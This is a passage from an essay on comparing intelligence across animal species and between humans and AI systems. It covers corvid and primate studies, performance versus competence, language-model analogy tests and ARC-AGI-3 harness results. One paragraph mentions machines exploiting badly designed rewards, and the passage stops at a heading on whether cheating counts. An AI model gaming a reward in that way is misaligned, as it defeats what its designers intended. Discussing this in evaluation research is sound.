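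*Performance of 4 Seed-Caching Corvid Species in Operant Tests* (Olson, 1995) reports an experiment that gave these four species two memory tasks, one for colour and one for position. In both, the bird had to choose whatever it had not just seen. The nutcrackers excelled at positions but had no comparable advantage with colours. If they had simply been hungrier, or calmer in the laboratory, they should have excelled at both. Ecological rationality would also lead us to expect this result, since a nutcracker has to find its seeds again whatever colour the ground is. Sherry (1999), in *Adaptive specialisations of memory in birds*, cites the result as a case of memory adapted to a species' way of life.

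Nutcrackers' advantage in remembering positions can't come from sharper perception of distance. In *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids*, Gibson and Kamil (2005) had nutcrackers, pinyon jays and scrub jays judge the distance between two landmarks on a screen. All three species could detect a difference of 20 mm, but the nutcrackers were the least precise.

The nutcrackers' advantage doesn't extend to every test of spatial memory. Gould-Beierle (2000), in *A comparison of four corvid species*, used a maze in which some of the correct places changed from trial to trial and others stayed the same. Pinyon jays and scrub jays did better than nutcrackers, and also better than jackdaws, which don't store food. So whether nutcrackers rank above scrub jays depends on which test of spatial memory is used. Supporters of specialisation could say that this maze was unlike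 a hillside full of buried seeds, but they would need to say beforehand which tests are similar enough to count. Otherwise they could explain away any result, which is the complaint people make about Macphail.

### Animals that beat people

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu had a better memory for numerals than university students. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen and then turned into white squares, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both succeeded about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, too short a time for the player to look around the screen, the students' success rate fell to about 40% while Ayumu's stayed at about 80%.

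Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that people could match his accuracy once they had practised too. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) trained two students, who then clearly outperformed him. These samples are too small to show that people in general remember numerals better than chimpanzees do, but the results remove the evidence for the opposite ranking. That evidence was always thin, because Ayumu's mother also became less accurate when the numerals appeared more briefly.

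Pigeons seem to have a better claim to outperforming humans on the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens one of the others to reveal that it has no prize, and the player may then switch to the remaining door. The first choice is right a third of the time, so switching wins two-thirds of the time, but many people think switching makes no difference.

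Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder (2010) gave pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys and a reward of grain. The birds switched from their first choice on about 36% of trials on the first day and about 96% on the thirtieth. By the end of 200 rounds, students still switched only about two-thirds of the time. At those rates, a pigeon would win about 65% of its games and a student about 56%.

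The students' behaviour looks rather like that of Bitterman's goldfish, because they chose the better option about as often as it was rewarded. Pigeons also matched their choices to the rewards in some of the experiments Bitterman describes, but here they learned to choose the better option almost every time. So we can't sort species into those that match and those that learn to choose the better option almost every time.

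The obvious criticism is again that the animals had much more practice than the people. The comparison also depends on the criterion. The pigeons are very good at this problem if we count food earned after a month of training, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they could explain why switching works, or work out the best move in a game with a hundred doors before playing it.

### One set of tests for children, apes, monkeys and ravens

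When two species are compared on one task at a time, it is easy to find a task that favours either one. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) instead gave a battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children. Half of the tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The other half concerned social skills, including copying a solution and following someone's gaze.

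| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 35% |

On these averages, the children rank above the chimpanzees as long as the social tests have any weight. If the two halves are weighted equally, the children average about 71% and the chimpanzees about 52%.

Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the social tests favoured the children. The experimenters were all human, so the children interacted with their own species, often with a parent close by, while the apes interacted with another species through a barrier. An ape experimenter might have got different results from both groups. This criticism applies much less to the comparison between chimpanzees and orangutans, because humans tested both.

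Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues (2012) gave the battery to baboons and long-tailed macaques. The monkeys did nearly as well as the apes, although chimpanzees were better than macaques at spatial tasks and at using tools. Simone Pika and colleagues (2020) then adapted it for ravens. At four months old, the ravens performed much like adult apes on most tests except the spatial ones, but the study tested only eight birds, all hand-raised, and they may not be typical of ravens.

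Macphail could have cited these results in his favour. But a test battery too coarse to separate the species could also have produced them. A test simple enough for toddlers and young ravens may miss differences that would appear on harder problems.

### Self-control in 36 species

Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks that require resisting an impulse. In one, an animal repeatedly finds food under the same cup, then watches the experimenter move it to another cup, and has to avoid going back to the old one. In the other, it learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The tube is then swapped for a transparent one, and the animal has to go round to the end instead of bumping into the side. Species with larger brains tended to do better, and great apes were among the best.

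Members of the crow family don't fit the pattern. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues ran the tube test on three species. Ravens succeeded on 100% of trials, jackdaws on 97% and New Caledonian crows on 92%. These scores match those of great apes, although a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Brain size may still predict self-control within groups of related species, but we can't use it to rank a raven against a chimpanzee.

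The cup task measures more than self-control, because an animal must also follow the experimenter's hand to choose the right cup. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues (2016) gave New Caledonian crows practice in following hands, and the birds' scores then rose to about the level of great apes. Monkeys and apes that live with human keepers may get this practice every day. Researchers would have to give a species similar experience before concluding that it lacks self-control.

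### Common factors within and across species

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists often explain this by a common factor called general intelligence. If animals have such a factor too, a few good tests might be enough to rank them.

Early work with rats suggested that ranking animals by intelligence would be difficult. In the first half of the twentieth century, Robert Tryon bred one strain of rats that was good at a maze ("bright") and another that was bad at it ("dull"). When L. V. Searle compared their descendants on various tasks in 1949, the dull rats did as well as or better than the bright ones on more than half of the tasks. Macphail cites this as evidence that the strains differed in traits such as motivation and activity but had the same capacity to learn.

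Studies disagree on whether a single general factor underlies cognitive differences between individual chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2010 and found no such factor, though spatial abilities formed a separate group. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) tested 99 chimpanzees on largely the same tasks and found a general factor. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it.

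Even a strong factor within each species wouldn't be enough to rank species. Suppose three animals of one species score 6, 7 and 8 on a memory test and, in the same order, 2, 3 and 4 on a reasoning test. Three animals of another species score 2, 3 and 4 on memory and, in the same order, 6, 7 and 8 on reasoning. Within each species, animals that remember better also reason better. But the first species is better at remembering and the second at reasoning, so their ranking depends on which test is used.

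Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) looked for a factor across species by searching the scientific literature on 62 primate species. They counted reports of new behaviour, learning from others, tool use, deception, and getting at hidden food, such as nuts in their shells. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, and a single factor explained about 65% of the variation. Species with high scores on this factor also tended to do better in laboratory tests of learning. Great apes scored highly, as did capuchins, baboons and macaques.

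The main worry is that the counts depend on who was watching. Reader and colleagues corrected for scientists studying some species much more than others, but it is harder to correct for observers who expect cunning from a chimpanzee and overlook it in a lemur. The categories also overlap. A chimpanzee that fishes for termites with a stick, as its mother does, could add to the counts for tool use, getting hidden food and learning from others, which would make those abilities look more closely related than they are. The counts' agreement with laboratory tests reduces this second worry, because overlapping reports can't explain why a species does well in a laboratory.

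In 2022 ManyPrimates, a collaboration between laboratories and zoos, published a test of whether 421 animals of 41 primate species could remember which cup hid a piece of food. The results gave a clear ranking on this one task. Apes did best, followed by the monkeys of Africa and Asia, and then by the monkeys of the Americas and the group that includes lemurs.

### Whether senses and bodies are part of intelligence

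Barton and Barrett (2025) argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that animals' minds evolved together with their ways of sensing and moving, and that nobody can say where seeing ends and thinking begins. They therefore reject the view, mostly shared by Macphail and his critics, that perception and movement get in the way of measuring intelligence.

Some of the evidence comes from the brain. The first visual area of a macaque's cortex is 51% of the size of the human one, but the later visual areas are only 14% of the size of ours, so they account for more of the difference between the species. These later areas also contribute to attention, working memory and handling numbers. It is therefore unclear which of these abilities would be left if a scientist tried to compare a macaque's intelligence with a person's by subtracting the effects of vision.

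Barton and Barrett also doubt that there is a single scale of animal intelligence. They think researchers look for planning, reasoning and self-control because humans value them, and they ask why people call crows "feathered apes" but never call humans wingless crows. Macphail also rejected a ranking of non-human species, but he thought their minds were too alike to rank, while Barton and Barrett think they differ in too many ways.

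This argument is a good reason not to dismiss a difference between species as "only" perception. A bat that finds a moth by its echo is doing something clever, even if the skill is sensory. But many contextual variables aren't part of an animal's mind in any interesting sense. A pigeon's mind is the same whether the experimenter asks for one peck or 20, and hunger doesn't make a goldfish more intelligent. Researchers still need to separate the effects of these variables from lasting differences between species.

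Anyone ranking species by intelligence also needs to say what makes an ability in one species the same as an ability in another. In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Figdor (2022) recommends following biologists, who trace traits to common ancestors instead of relying on resemblance. A narwhal's tusk and a human canine are versions of the same tooth, though they look nothing alike, while the wings of bats and insects do the same job but evolved separately. When ravens and apes get the same score on a test, their abilities may also have evolved separately. This matters a great deal to someone studying how minds evolved, but much less to someone who only wants to know which animal solves more of the problems. We can compare how fast bats and dragonflies fly even though their wings have different origins.

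### Which rankings survive

The ranking most consistent across tasks puts humans above other animals in the range of problems they can learn to solve. Even Macphail accepted it. Some animals still outperform humans at particular tasks, such as finding moths in the dark without instruments. We can also infer little from this ranking about people without language, education or tools, whom researchers hardly ever test.

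Among nonhuman primates, great apes fairly consistently outperform most monkeys in memory and self-control, and scientists report a wider variety of clever behaviour from them in the wild. Their lead is smaller on the test battery that Herrmann and colleagues designed, so it holds on average, with exceptions. Researchers have no comparable agreement on how ravens rank against apes, or pigeons against monkeys. Goldfish and rats differ in some of their responses to rewards, but we don't know how to turn these differences into a ranking.

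We may not always be able to turn differences between species into a ranking. Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, describes intelligent behaviour as general, flexible, directed at goals and responsive to experience, without reference to any particular species. Generality and flexibility come in degrees, so one species might cope with more kinds of situation while another adapts faster when a familiar situation changes. Even if further experiments measured both abilities accurately, we might still not know which matters more.

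Other disputes depend on missing evidence. For example, to settle whether pigeons and monkeys differ in their grasp of sameness, specialists in each species could design the version of the task they think suits it best, and both teams could then try both versions. They would agree in advance on which rewards, displays and training methods to try, train the animals until they stopped improving, and publish the result even if one species failed. If pigeons failed under every agreed condition, Macphail's supporters could suggest another, but they would have to explain why they had left it out.

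To test for general intelligence across species, researchers would need to give many species a wide range of tasks, including some that don't resemble human puzzles. They could rank the species on half of the tasks and use that ranking to predict results on the other half. If the predictions were accurate for birds and fish as well as primates, a single ranking would have some value. If they were accurate only for similar tasks or closely related species, a separate score for each ability would be more useful.

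## Whether a test can be fair to different kinds of mind

Pigeons that had failed to match new items succeeded once researchers changed the training. Some differences between people and machines may disappear in the same way. If so, they result from poor testing and don't show that success is relative. If a blind pupil and a sighted pupil take a printed history exam, the blind pupil will get no marks, but this doesn't mean she knows no history. If she takes the exam in Braille and gets the higher mark, the ranking reverses, but only because the printed exam was a bad test of her knowledge.

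### Misleading successes and misleading failures

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) recommends treating machines as psychologists treat infants and animals, by separating what they do in a test from what they are capable of. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction to explain why people stumble over sentences whose grammar they know. Most English speakers struggle with "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", though it only repeats a construction they understand in "The mouse the cat bit died". They know the grammar but don't have enough working memory to parse the sentence. By contrast, someone who can't understand a Mandarin sentence because they never learned the language lacks the competence.

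A test can also make a subject look more capable than it is. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her NeurIPS 2025 lecture. Clever Hans was a German horse that answered questions about arithmetic, clocks and playing cards by tapping a hoof. He could do it even when his trainer was away, and in 1904 a board concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Instead of doing arithmetic, Hans was watching for a slight change of expression that told him when to stop tapping. He was remarkably skilled at this, and Pfungst couldn't suppress the change in his own face even when he tried.

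Psychologists made the opposite mistake with infants. Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and inferred that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think babies do know this but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. Babies also drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something.

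Indirect measures like staring and reaching need controls too. In 2007 researchers reported that infants who had watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down nearly always reached for the helper. A second group noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scenes. When the climber bounced in the hindering scenes instead, infants preferred the hinderer, and when it bounced in both, they had no preference. The first team replied in 2015 that the new scenes made the climber's goal hard to recognise. In 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell tells this story because such exchanges are normal in psychology but rare in AI research.

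### Equal conditions and suitable conditions

Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. His examples come mainly from neural networks that label pictures.

One way to make a test fairer is to give the machine human limitations. Changing a picture of a cat too slightly for people to notice can make a network label it a dog. A person's eyes may lose the detail that misleads the network, so this mistake doesn't prove that networks see differently from us. Elsayed and colleagues therefore passed the pictures through a model of the human retina before the networks classified them. The changes then had to give the cat visibly doglike features to fool the networks, and people who saw the altered picture only briefly also tended to call it a dog.

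Researchers can also give people a machine's limitations. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "grey bars on a swirly background". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers dispute this analysis, though their re-analysis still found some agreement above chance. The limited choice of labels therefore explains part of the difference between people and networks, but it is unclear how much.

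The third way is to give each subject different materials. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the patch shrinks slightly further. When researchers tested networks on patches they had chosen by testing people, the networks' accuracy declined gradually. When another team chose patches by testing a network, the network's accuracy collapsed as well, which weakened the earlier evidence for a fundamental difference between people and networks.

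Some differences remain after all these adjustments. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to classify two simple shapes as the same or different, and all nine did little or no better than chance. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Blurred vision doesn't explain this difference, and neither do the answer options, since people and networks chose between the same two. Even ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone compares the networks to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised among people who used sign language with him. Signing doesn't require speech, so Nim's vocal tract couldn't have been the obstacle, yet he learned only some words and short phrases and never mastered the grammar. Firestone applies his conclusion only to networks of the kind tested.

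### The human side of the comparison

A test can be unfair because the examiner imagines the human competitor at their best. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation". An examiner with this bias defines a mental ability in human terms and exaggerates how well humans meet that definition.

Buckner's first example is the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people do. He suggests that ten minutes with a new toy might be more fairly counted as tens of thousands of examples than as one. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes, and the brain replays memories during sleep.

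Counting games replayed in memory as practice narrows the gap between human and program but may not close it. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. If Lee's memory had replayed each game 100 times, the program would still have had at least 20 times as much practice. We also don't know whether replaying an old game teaches as much as playing a new one.

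Critics also complain that machines exploit a badly designed reward instead of doing what the designer wanted. Buckner replies that people do this too. Some players of the video game *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points, and nobody concludes that these players can't learn. He is also suspicious of critics who deny that networks do "real" learning because the networks can't give a formal proof of what they have learned, since children learn to walk without being able to give one.

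Buckner's argument concerns only whether a comparison is fair. He accepts that there may be good reasons to ask more of machines. A hospital, for example, may reasonably demand a better explanation from a diagnostic program than doctors can give of their own hunches. But it can't then cite the program's failure to meet that higher standard as evidence that doctors are better at explaining themselves.

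### Auxiliary oversight and mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers are much more willing to explain away a language model's successes than its failures. One of the two biases they describe, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack that competence. This overlooks auxiliary factors, which can make a model fail even when it has the competence. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factors.

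- **Auxiliary task demands** are things a test requires besides the competence it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) compared two ways of testing whether language models are sensitive to grammar. They could ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they could check which one it gives the higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because a model can follow the rules of grammar without being able to answer questions about them.
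- **Test-time computational bottlenecks** are limits on how much calculation a model can do before it answers. In one example, someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars needs larger jars because "the ___ were too big". An experimental model that could repeat its internal processing first favoured "jars" and then, after more repetitions, the correct answer, "glow sticks".
- **Mechanistic interference** occurs when one process inside a model disrupts another. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier continued to spoil its results on new sums until later in its training.

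Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model lacks a competence if it succeeds by a different method from ours. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that adds correctly by an unfamiliar method. If the method also works for new numbers, they see no reason to deny that the model can add. A model that had only memorised a table of sums would be different, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

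Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point but don't want every detail of human thinking to become a requirement. If the definition of memory mentioned neurons, no experiment could show that a computer had memory. It is better to ask whether the model's method is general, because an examiner can test that with new cases.

### Nested sentences

Two disputes about language models show how hard it is to apply these ideas. The first concerns *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021), which used sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red." The outer verb, "are", has to agree with "keys", and the inner verb, "holds", with "man". For each verb, the researchers checked whether a model gave the right form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would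 be right half the time.

They tested four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Without the words "near the cabinets", the largest model was almost always right about both verbs. When a three-word phrase like this was added, all four models fell below chance on the inner verb if its singular subject stood between two plural nouns. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so something must have misled the models, probably the plural nouns. The models stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though it is further from its subject.

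In an earlier experiment, people also found the inner verb harder than the outer one but still performed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models had a shortcoming in processing nested structure.

Andrew Lampinen objected in 2023 that the conditions were unequal. Millière and Rathkopf explain that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the test sentences with no preparation. Lampinen put a few example sentences in front of each question. Language models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced. Millière (2024) reports in *Language Models as Models of Language* that Lampinen also found people were near chance on the first difficult sentences they saw, even after their training.

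A few example sentences are very little from which to learn how English verbs agree, and copying does not easily explain the models' success with deeper nesting, though it is possible that the examples taught them the skill being tested. The same is possible for the people, who seem to have improved during the experiment. Lakretz and colleagues' result still holds for unprepared GPT-2 models, but it is weak evidence that people have a competence that language models lack.

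The dispute also shows that a direct measure isn't enough to make a test fair. Lakretz and colleagues compared probabilities, as Hu and Frank recommend, so the models didn't have to answer any questions about grammar. The models' only disadvantage was that they lacked the preparation the people had.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? The usual answer is *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates on problems of this kind, some much harder. Without any practice, GPT-3 did about as well as people or better on these and several other kinds of analogy.

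The ordinary alphabet appears all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore invented alphabets with the letters in a new order. One begins *x y l k w b f z t n j r q a*. If *xylk* changes to *xylw*, then *tnjr* should change to *tnjq*. They also used problems in which the last letter moves forward two places, so that *xylk* becomes *xylb* and *tnjr* becomes *tnja*. GPT-3 did worse on these problems. Hodel and West tested people mainly to check that the problems made sense, and did not treat human scores as the standard for analogical reasoning.

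Lewis and Mitchell also found that GPT models did much worse with altered alphabets, while people did about as well as before. They inferred that the models' ability to draw analogies was not general.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new problems also require counting places in a list, which language models do badly. They tested GPT-4 with and without the ability to write and run code, and compared it with 99 people on one-place problems and 97 on two-place problems. GPT-4 did significantly worse than people when it couldn't use code, but the difference was no longer significant when it could (*p* = 0.50). GPT-4 wrote the code itself and used it only to find the letters' positions, so it still had to work out the rule.

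This supports the counting explanation, but the two versions of GPT-4 also differed in how much they reasoned. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only an answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first. The improvement might therefore have come partly from the extra reasoning, which would make the obstacle a computational bottleneck. Webb and colleagues could have separated the two effects by letting GPT-4 reason in words without running code. The version with code also attempted only 120 problems, so an accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and GPT-4 might still have been somewhat worse or better than people.

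In a later study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) checked whether models understood the new alphabets. They shuffled up to 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and asked which one came directly after or before another. The models mostly answered correctly. This makes it less likely that a model fails because it can't find the next letter, though it might find the letter when that is the only task and still lose its place in a longer problem.

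The two sides may also mean different things by analogical reasoning. Webb and colleagues mean recognising a relation and applying it elsewhere, and they treat finding one's place in the alphabet as a separate skill. Someone who thinks a good reasoner should be able to apply a relation in any new ordering will count finding one's place as part of analogical reasoning. Buckner warns that people can mistake disagreements about definitions for disagreements about facts. More experiments can show why GPT-4 failed, but they can't determine which of these abilities should count as analogical reasoning.

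### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Tests of newer models provide examples of both mistakes. Mitchell and her colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" or "horizontal". Each puzzle shows how some coloured grids change, and the solver has to change another grid in the same way. The models received the grids as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. They also had to state the rule they used.

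When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 stated a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to give the right answer. Gemini gave a rule about the sizes of the code numbers, which the puzzle's designers had chosen arbitrarily. A score based only on correct grids would overestimate how often the models had grasped the idea.

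The models did badly when given the puzzles as pictures, but sometimes they produced the right rule and then failed to apply it because they got the size of the grid wrong. A score based on correct grids would therefore underestimate them in this format. The percentages describe the systems of 2025, and models released since then score higher on such puzzles.

Marking Gemini down just because people wouldn't think of its rule would be chauvinistic. It was given only numbers, and its rule did fit the examples. But such a rule depends on which number stands for which color. If the examiners swapped the numbers that stand for red and blue throughout the puzzle, a solver that had understood "horizontal" would give the same answer in the new code, while one that relied on the sizes of the numbers might not. Changes like this can distinguish an unusual but general method from one that works only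 by accident.

### When to stop making excuses

Anyone determined to defend a model can blame each failure on another auxiliary factor, much as Macphail's critics accuse him of doing with animals. If GPT-4 had failed even with code, a defender could have blamed the wording of the question, and then the number of examples. If no result could count against the defence, we learn nothing from it about what the model can do. The defender needs evidence of the obstacle that is independent of the failure it is supposed to explain.

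The simplest evidence would come from testing the obstacle on its own. If counting is the problem, the same model should make mistakes when asked for the fourteenth letter of a shuffled alphabet, with no analogy involved. It should also do worse on analogies that require more counting. Lewis and Mitchell's questions about neighbouring letters partly test this, and their results don't favour the defence.

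Researchers can also remove the obstacle, provided that their help doesn't contain the answer. A list of letters' positions is acceptable because it doesn't reveal the rule. Letting Clever Hans see the face of someone who knows the answer is not, because the person's expression can give it away. Researchers can check this by giving the same help to a system that can't solve the problems even with the ordinary alphabet. If that system also starts to succeed, the help probably gives away the answer.

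Millière and Rathkopf think looking inside the model is the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. In the small network that learned clock arithmetic, researchers could identify the general method while memorised answers were still interfering with the network's output. This is much harder in a large model, and Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a pattern inside a network that contributes little to the network's behaviour.

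If none of this reveals an obstacle, repeated failure should count as evidence that the ability is missing. Some further adjustment might have helped Nim with grammar or Kim's networks with sameness, but each sensible adjustment that fails makes this less likely.

Researchers should examine successes with the same discipline. Mitchell recommends that they test for tricks that could produce the right answers, vary the problems in ways that shouldn't matter, and study the errors, not just report the percentage correct. She also wants them to publish negative results and repeat each other's experiments, which AI conferences often dismiss as lacking novelty. These habits would help defenders of language models as much as critics. Researchers arrived at the counting explanation by asking why GPT-4 failed, which they couldn't have learned from its accuracy alone.

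### Obstacles that are part of the job

Whether a test should include an obstacle depends on the question it is meant to answer. Suppose an interpreter speaks two languages perfectly but freezes in front of an audience. A linguist studying her grammar should test her in private. A court that needs a trial interpreter should test her in a courtroom, because freezing there would harm the defendant however good her grammar is. Both tests are fair, and both results can be correct even if she passes the first and fails the second.

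Whether GPT-4 should be allowed to run code to count also depends on what the test is for. A psychologist testing whether it can draw analogies has good reason to let it run code. A company that plans to use it without code should test it without code, since customers will get the wrong answers whatever the cause. In ordinary use, a model's tools depend on its harness, the software around it, so the same model may succeed in one product and fail in another. The model is then much like Otto, who finds his way better with his notebook than without it.

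This also affects which tools the human competitors should have. People solving the shuffled-alphabet problems could look back at the alphabet as often as they liked, but they couldn't run code. That is reasonable if the aim is to give each side what it needs to show whether it can draw analogies. But if an employer is deciding whether to give such work to a person or to a model with a computer, the person should have a computer too, unless they wouldn't have one on the job.

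## What it takes to show that an artificial system exceeds humans

People who announce that AI exceeds humans, or soon will, often don't specify the task or which humans they mean. An employer choosing between a person and a model for one job knows both what the work is and who the person is.

### Definitions of a superior machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a slightly lower bar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Brundage (2015), in a review of the book, writes "virtually all areas" instead. The words "of interest" let Bostrom ignore tasks that nobody cares about, but they don't specify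 whose interests count.

Good's definition requires a machine to beat the best person at every intellectual activity, while Bostrom's allows it to fall behind at a few. Bostrom's definition mentions only "humans", which could mean the best current minds, typical adults or a large team. Elsewhere in the book, he compares superintelligence with the best current human minds.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls a machine AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He acknowledges that in using both terms he assumes there is a way to compare intelligence between systems.

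| | Mathematics | Diplomacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 95 | 40 | 67.5 |
| Omar | 40 | 95 | 67.5 |
| Machine | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the average measures intelligence and Nadia and Omar are the only people, the machine is AI+. It isn't ultraintelligent, even if we drop the word "far" from Good's definition, because Nadia is better than the machine at mathematics and Omar is better at diplomacy. If they divide the work, they beat the machine at both.

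The claim that a system "exceeds humans" is incomplete until someone names the tasks, the people, the resources each side may use, and the criterion. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". This is easy to believe, since even a pocket calculator surpasses everyone at long division, so whether the claim is interesting depends on which domains he meant.

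The choice of tasks can also change which of two models is ahead. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164.

### The same model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. Before launching it, the organisation ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The scoring rule squares the ratio of this baseline to the number of actions the system takes, so a system that solves a level in 40 actions when the baseline is 20 earns only a quarter of the credit.

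ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
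| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. With the Standard harness, its best score was far below what a player at the baseline would get. So whether Astra exceeds people at these games depends on the software around it.

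ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies, because all of them get the same interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and a model that loses its reasoning after every move is at a disadvantage. In a third set-up, Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict where guards would patrol. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

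Confusion between harnesses also exaggerated Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had already described how much a similar harness change helped Sol. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra still leads, but by a smaller margin of 62.7% to 7.8%.

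People are still ahead on cost. ARC Prize paid its players $115 for a session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. The $18,817 it spent on Astra's best run would have paid people to play over 1,000 games, far more than the test has, even if they had completed every one. ARC Prize adds that most of this pay is for people's time. The energy their brains used would have cost about 0.6 cents per session at the price of electricity.

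The baseline also differs from both the average person's performance and the best person's, because it is the median among only those who finish. Suppose ten people try a level, four finish it in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions, and six give up. The baseline is then 35 actions. A system that needs 36 falls short of it but does better than eight of the ten people. A system that needs 34 beats the baseline but uses more actions than the two best players, so it doesn't meet Good's standard even for this level.

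OpenAI president Greg Brockman said at Astra's launch that people may look back and conclude that AGI arrived with this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most human work.

### Whether cheating counts

The research organisation METR tests how long a task AI models can complete, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in much less than ten hours.

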